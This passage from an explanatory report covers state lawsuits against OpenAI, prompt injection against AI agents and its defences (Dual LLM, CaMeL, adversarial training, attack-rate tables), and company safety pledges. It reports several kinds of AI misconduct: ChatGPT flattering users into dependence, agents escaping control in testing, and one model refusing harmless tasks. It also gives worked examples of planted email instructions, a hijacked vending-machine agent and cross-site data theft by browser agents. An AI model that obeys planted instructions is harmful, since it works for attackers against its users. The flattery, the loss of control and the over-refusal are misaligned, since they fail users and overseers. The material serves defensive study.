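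Part of this objection is that companies benefit from warning of extinction. The warning makes their products sound powerful, and they may prefer a debate about the future to one about their current customers. The executives who signed the May statement kept building larger models, so the suspicion was reasonable.

Defenders of the letters reply that the same defences often serve both purposes. Watermarks, audits and legal liability were also in the pause letter, and monitoring can catch a fraudster as well as a misbehaving agent. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is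 good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how the letters affected research funding or politicians' time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

### The states' lawsuits

Private plaintiffs had already sued OpenAI over present harms when states began to sue in 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June, naming both the company and Sam Altman. In the announcement *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleged that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group.

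Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

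OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It added that no system can be perfect and that rules should cover the whole industry rather than one company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the eight suits may predate it. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

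The states say these harms were foreseeable, and the published record supports that claim. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues described excessive trust in human-like chatbots. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answer, that this can get worse as models grow, and that users may come to depend on the models. The record does not show whether ChatGPT caused the injuries or whether OpenAI misled its customers about the risk, which are questions for the courts.

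California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns the training and testing of new models, whereas the defences in the table protect a model's users after release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed such protections during training and testing. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

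California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order to end the alleged practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, and that OpenAI took it seriously. The company has also said it is isolating its tests more strictly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

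Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits go further and ask judges to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. This restriction is close to what the signatories of the superintelligence statement wanted, except that a company would have to obey a court order. A judge who granted the request would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, which researchers have not agreed on.

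## Warnings that AI agents obey instructions hidden in what they read, 2022 onwards

The first version of ChatGPT could not browse the web or open its users' email. Within months, developers were connecting language models to both, so models began to act on text written by strangers. This exposed users to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys an instruction planted in the text it reads. Prompt injection is a form of misuse, but the attacker is usually someone other than the agent's user and can plant the instruction without breaking into the user's computer.

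### Why a model cannot tell orders from data

Ordinary software once had a similar flaw. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can type SQL and add a command of their own. This attack, called SQL injection, has a structural fix called the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer called ___", and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a name to look up, even if it contains SQL.

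Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The surrounding software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token. A developer can label part of the sequence as data, but the label is just more text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a program that uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. If a CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

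Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in documents, or mark the documents more clearly. Either method makes the model less likely to obey those instructions, but it may still do so.

### From a translation trick to a general warning

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 did so even when the prompt warned it about such tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection (Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). That week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

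Willison hoped developers would eventually be able to send a model instructions and data separately, as they do with a database. One version of GPT-3 already accepted the two in separate fields, but it still followed instructions placed in the data field. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, written four days after he named the problem, Willison said he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build into existing models.

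In these first cases, people attacked a program by typing to it directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) warned that an attacker could also plant instructions in a web page or an email for somebody else's assistant to read. They called this indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked on Bing's chatbot, which followed instructions hidden from the user on a web page. They predicted theft of private data, fraud and worms. A worm could spread because an email assistant that reads and sends messages could pass a planted instruction on to other people's assistants.

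Greshake and colleagues first published their paper in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot that month and well before most of the agents discussed below. They warned that companies were adding language models to products without adequate guardrails or safety evaluations.

In December 2025 the NCSC published David C's judgement that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. He advised organisations to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, the job may not suit a language model. He feared that AI would repeat the history of SQL injection, which programmers had known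 about since the 1990s but which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases.

### An inbox with a planted instruction

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise four unread emails. Three are from colleagues. The fourth is from a stranger and contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's mail to an outside address. An unprotected assistant might handle this as follows:

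1. The software fetches the emails and adds them to the user's request.
2. The model reads everything as one text, takes the planted sentence for part of its task and asks the software to forward the mail.
3. The software cannot tell why the model made this request, so it carries it out.
4. The user sees a normal summary and has no reason to suspect anything.

Researchers have proposed several designs that would interrupt this sequence at different points.

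Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed separating planning from reading by using two models with ordinary software, called the controller, between them. The planning model can use tools but never sees emails, which a second model without tools reads instead.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It tells the controller to fetch the emails and store them as item A.
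2. It then tells the controller to have the reading model summarise A and store the result as item B.
3. The reading model meets the planted sentence, but has no means of forwarding anything.
4. The planning model, which knows B only by its label, tells the controller to show B to the user.

The user's mail is not forwarded, because the planted instruction never reaches a model that could act on it. The instruction can still distort the summary, for example by adding a line that urges the user to visit a fraudulent website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and more awkward to use, and one programming mistake that lets the emails reach the planning model would undo the protection.

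**Tracking where data came from.** Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to an accountant whose address is in one of the emails. This plan includes sending mail, so the planted sentence only has to make the reading model return the wrong address. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that deals with this case. The planning model writes its plan as a short program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks this against a set of rules before using any tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks can catch.

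A rule might allow private mail to go only to addresses the user typed or had already saved. CaMeL would then block the summary from going to the stranger. It would also block it from going to the accountant if the user had neither typed nor saved that address, so somebody has to write rules that stop theft without making the assistant useless.

**Limit which abilities an agent combines.** Willison also set out rules for any model that reads text from outsiders. It should have no tools that an attacker could abuse, and if it can also see private data, it should have no way to send anything out, including through links and images. Under these rules the inbox assistant can read and summarise messages but not forward them, so it cannot carry out the planted instruction. It also cannot forward a message when the user wants it to. Willison described the rules as extremely limiting. Meta's "Agents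 Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), is a later attempt at a practical rule of this kind.

Some tasks need less drastic limits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper that Willison summarised, describes an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A planted instruction in one file can get that file wrongly included or left out, but it cannot affect other files or change where the invoices are sent. But the paper, as quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, calls reliable safety guarantees for general-purpose agents unlikely while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

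The assistant could show the user the outside address and wait for approval before forwarding anything. An attentive user would refuse a malicious request. But if the assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and an attack happens once a year, the user will correctly approve nearly 11,000 requests for each one they should refuse. Willison expected people to start approving everything as fast as possible, and pointed out that constant questions defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

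OpenAI has tried to ask users for approval less often. Blockchain News describes a feature called Safe Url, which looks for attempts to send data from a conversation to a third party, shows the user exactly what would be sent, and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees. Users can more easily take these requests seriously because they concern only one kind of action, but the feature would not stop an instruction to delete the user's inbox.

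### How well CaMeL works

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that a coordinating agent divided the work among two to four specialists. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. One of CaMeL's designers co-wrote the paper.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to the team |
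|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Results varied widely around the average, with two of the five models accounting for nearly all the successful attacks. The newest models resisted almost all attacks without help. Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects limited ability rather than caution, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and may have been unable to carry out an attacker's instructions either. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score does not prove it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model and stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large trial.

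They had also turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, since any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. The results therefore come from separating the plan from the data, and are little evidence of how well the rules would protect the accountant's summary.

Every attack that got past CaMeL relied on untrusted text being treated as trusted once one agent passed it to another. For example, a coordinating agent treats text that another agent fetched from a website as untrusted, but when it includes that text in a message to a third agent, the third agent treats the whole message as an order from its user. The team is therefore insecure even though each agent is secure by itself. The extended version fixes this by passing instructions and outside data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does.

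Neither version is completely secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite Garby and colleagues' finding that CaMeL's record-keeping can miss indirect influence. If untrusted text determines which of two values the program uses, CaMeL may still label the chosen value as trusted.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced performance substantially, though less for the strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to finish its plan before it sees any data. It can plan to copy the tasks in an email to a to-do list, because the steps are the same whatever the email contains, but it cannot plan how to "deal with" an email it has not read.

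This limit matters more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the design could work there, but the planner had to foresee what might be on the screen and what might go wrong. If each of ten steps can turn out in two ways, a complete plan may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. According to the paper, better planning models should reduce the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues' finding of smaller losses for strong models supports this.

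### Training models to resist

The leading developers have mostly tried to make the model itself less likely to obey hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an updated form of the adversarial training that researchers developed for image classifiers. OpenAI trained one model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while training those models to resist the attacks and finish their tasks. GPT-Red was rewarded for each successful attack, so it had to find new ones as the other models improved. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

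GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another expensive item to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order.

Developers now publish how often attacks on their models succeed:

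| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Planted instructions | 3.77% |
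| GPT-6 Astra | Planted instructions | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Outside test by Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, show how much the setting matters. Repeated attempts are also far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 98% of attackers would succeed within 20 attempts (1 − 0.822²⁰), but only 78.6% had succeeded after 200. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

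The later figures show rapid progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18 in one generation. But OpenAI measured this with GPT-Red's attacks and had trained Astra using the same approach, so other attackers may do better. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to 2.3% could have produced the same result. Opus 5's Gray Swan result, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, is better evidence because an outside security firm designed the test.

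TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in real use. They could overstate the risk, because real attackers are mostly less skilled than GPT-Red, or understate it, because a real attacker can keep trying. Small rates still matter because planting text costs almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.21%, about 210 of every 100,000 planted instructions would succeed.

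Models can be trained to resist hidden instructions without becoming much less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. Fable 5, however, often refused harmless tasks in the AgentDojo tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect this was because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclosed

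In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, five operated a browser, phone or computer, and 13 automated work inside businesses. The researchers read public documents and tried demonstrations, but did not test the agents' safety themselves.

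| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the most worrying. Products from 25 developers had no published internal safety results, and outsiders could find no defence against prompt injection in products from 23. Nine had no documented guardrails of any kind. Three coding agents asked for approval before editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments.

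Some of these defences may exist without public documentation. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Business products may also leave safeguards to customers, who know less about the model than its maker does. Seven of the 13 business agents offered optional guardrails but documented no isolation.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them cannot show a trend.

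On this evidence, isolation, limited tools, user approval and training against injection all rate as partial, and all came after deployment at scale. Separating planning from reading rates as absent from public products. A product may use that design unannounced, since the index does not record it separately, but the published tests of CaMeL, which uses it, were run on research software.

### What browsing and coding agents shipped with

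Practice varied widely among the products in the index in 2025. ChatGPT Agent, for example, worked on a remote virtual computer with limited network access, asked the user before steps such as making a purchase, and had its own safety report. Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, carried out the tasks users gave it without asking for confirmation. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of Comet and no isolation. Security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into Comet that year.

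Coding agents were generally better documented. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight of the index's safety categories, and OpenAI's Codex also had its own safety report and outside testing. Claude Code was still among the eight agents for which the index recorded security incidents or concerns.

More careful products had weaknesses too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an OpenAI agent and found ordinary software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. Its testers combined those flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent and, according to OpenAI, took control about half the time. They could then impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

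OpenAI released its browser, Atlas, in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch announcement said little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to the July report on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's security chief gave a fuller account within days. The company later described an automated attacker it had trained to find weaknesses in Atlas, and in December it acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Anthropic moved more gradually, releasing its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview. It reported stronger resistance to injection when it launched a later version.

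George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Browsers have relied on a related boundary since 1995, the same-origin policy, which generally keeps one website from reading another's data. A page of recipes, for example, cannot read the bank account open in the next tab, but an agent that can see both tabs can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026 and found that in four of them, text on one page could make the agent carry data across sites.

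That summer, the security firm LayerX also got all six of the AI browser tools it tested to reveal sensitive data by presenting the request as part of a game. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June. In July, four research teams compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

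These failures and the low attack success rates that developers publish can both be true, because a researcher needs only one attack that works, while a published rate averages over many attacks that mostly fail. Several of the products also used older or weaker models than those with the best scores. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after the browser tests, so the tests do not show how a browser built on it would perform.

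## Company safety pledges and how far they were kept, 2023 onwards

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law written for the most capable AI models. Governments instead asked developers for promises, which companies made in three main rounds in 2023 and 2024. The promises included defences that researchers had already proposed, such as red teaming and bounties.

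### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out:

| Commitment | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Test new models, with outside help, for dangers that include weapons, hacking and the ability to copy themselves |
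| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and ways round safeguards |
| Weight security | Limit who can reach unreleased weights, and watch for insiders who might steal them |
| Outside reports | Reward people who find weaknesses |
| Marking content | Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable |
| Public reports | Publish each major model's abilities, limits and safety tests |
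| Research on social risks | Study bias, privacy and similar harms |
| Public benefit | Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change |

An inspector could at least partly check most of the first six commitments, but the last two are too broad to check. The commitment on marking content leaves out text, although researchers had suggested watermarking text in 2021.

Where the commitments referred to particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September version changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the first wording, a company that trailed OpenAI could have released several new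 models without any duty to test them, whereas under the second the duty began with its next flagship.

### Bletchley and testing before release

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, at Bletchley Park. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". China and the United States signed. The declaration gives developers of the most capable systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but testing is the only specific measure it includes.

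A smaller group, without China, discussed testing the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten companies and laboratories agreed with governments that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do some of this work. The document does not commit any company to hand over a specific model by a set date. The government told the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

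This vagueness soon caused trouble. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Access later improved in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let a government institute test their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let that institute's successor, CAISI, check before release whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to a summary of a report in The Guardian (2026). The pledge to allow government testing before release was therefore partly kept, and the testing came after companies had already deployed models at scale.

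### Seoul and the promise to stop

The strongest promise came at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy database, commits each company to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and to explain how it will keep its models below that level. Each company also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below that level.

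Each company sets its own thresholds, though the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

As a group, the signatories partly kept their promise to publish these plans, known as safety frameworks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that had by then made the promise had published a framework. Ten of those 12 were among the 16 original signatories. The six original signatories without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still needed to publish one in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's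 *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety.

### How a framework works

A framework links a dangerous ability to a test and the test to a safeguard. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, which it calls CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), shows the steps:

1. The company describes a route to catastrophe. Here, people without specialist training use a model to make a weapon.
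2. It sets a threshold. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
3. It tests the model. Staff may ask it questions that experts have written, or compare novices who use it with novices who do not. They have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses to answer during a test may look harmless.
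4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds the safeguards the framework requires, such as filters on dangerous topics and stronger protection for the weights.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the release. For the most dangerous abilities, some frameworks also require it to stop development.

With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took the fourth step as a precaution, before it knew whether the model had reached the threshold.

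The result can depend on what the model is compared with in the third step. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice had a 2% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with those tools, and three successive models raise it to 4%, 6% and 8%. The third model quadruples the 2021 chance but raises the chance with the previous model by only a third, so a company that always compared a new model with the last one might never reach its threshold. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this could let Meta discount an ability that a rival's public model already provides.

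The thresholds are also vague about how much help counts. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify whether the 1.4-fold improvement estimated in the 2026 laboratory trial with novices is significant. Even an agreed threshold of a twofold improvement would have left the trial inconclusive, because its plausible range includes values above and below 2. Microsoft argues that thresholds without numbers give useful flexibility while the science is young. That is reasonable, but it also lets a company that wants to release its product decide whether the threshold has been met.

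METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks found large gaps:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 |
| Protection for weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks deal more fully with misuse than with loss of control. Nearly all cover weapons or cyberattacks, but METR lists loss of control, misalignment, self-replication or advanced autonomy in only five. Several others cover the related danger of AI speeding up AI research.

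Some frameworks also commit companies to very little. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

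The average score was 53.3%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. (The preprint gave 52.3%, and the abstract of the final version gives 54%.) OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, well above those that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

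Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for dealing with insider threats. Rewards for outsiders who report problems had the next lowest average, 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero.

These scores measure disclosure, and actual practice may be better or worse. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well, say nothing and score zero. Silence about security can be sensible, because a detailed description helps thieves. Some of the zeros also mean little because several signatories mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect.

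Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking content, but many got full marks because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety, since all belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Salesforce claimed that its existing bounty programme met the commitment on outside reports but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, and it got no point.

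Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. The scores were yes-or-no and averaged about half, so two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time, which makes the agreement only moderate. Wang and colleagues blame this largely on the vague wording of commitments such as "protecting children".

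The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because companies might have taken the same steps without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require regular public reports.

### Five levels of protection for weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so weak security can undo most other protections. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024.

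In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, a second login step |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with sensitive access logged |
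| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in use by customers; eight independent layers |

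The growing number of layers is a form of defence in depth, which helps much less if the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator who can change several of them.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the largest models occupying terabytes while their answers are short. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If hardware capped the connection at 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, but the system could still send roughly 20,000 words of text every second. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful. Others thought they would not work and would seriously harm legitimate use, which is plausible for a service with millions of users.

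The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some believed level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of a standard for that level.

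Developers have disclosed little about which RAND security level they have reached. Anthropic says it has implemented its own "ASL-3" standard, which should protect it against most attackers who try to steal weights, according to ailabwatch, a critical newsletter on AI companies. That standard, as described, does not match a RAND level exactly. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection roughly equal to levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's abilities, with about level 4 for models that can do AI research almost without people. The framework does not show what protection Google has actually built. The Future of Life Institute could not assess spending on weight security because companies rarely publish it. On this evidence, weight security is partial at the leading companies, and outsiders have little way to check it.

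### A third of the budget

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers wrote in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. An auditor could check this in principle, but someone would first have to decide which spending counts. A company could, for example, count all its training on human feedback, which it would pay for anyway to improve its products.

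There is little public evidence of what companies spend on safety. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index measures the share of a company's budget that goes to safety. The index instead covers published safety research and support for outside researchers.

OpenAI had made a similar measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share. As far as outsiders can tell, the requested third of spending is therefore absent, though a company could be spending more than it discloses.

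### Retreat from the promise to pause

The institute's index of July 2026 covers nine companies. Seven outside reviewers graded them on evidence gathered up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. Five companies also answered a survey.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
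| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

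The institute is not neutral, as it organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Three of the reviewers co-wrote the *Science* paper. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights, because their customers choose their own safety controls. It added that outsiders can examine open models. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

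OpenAI and Anthropic both cite competition as a reason for limiting their safety pledges. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the decision. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

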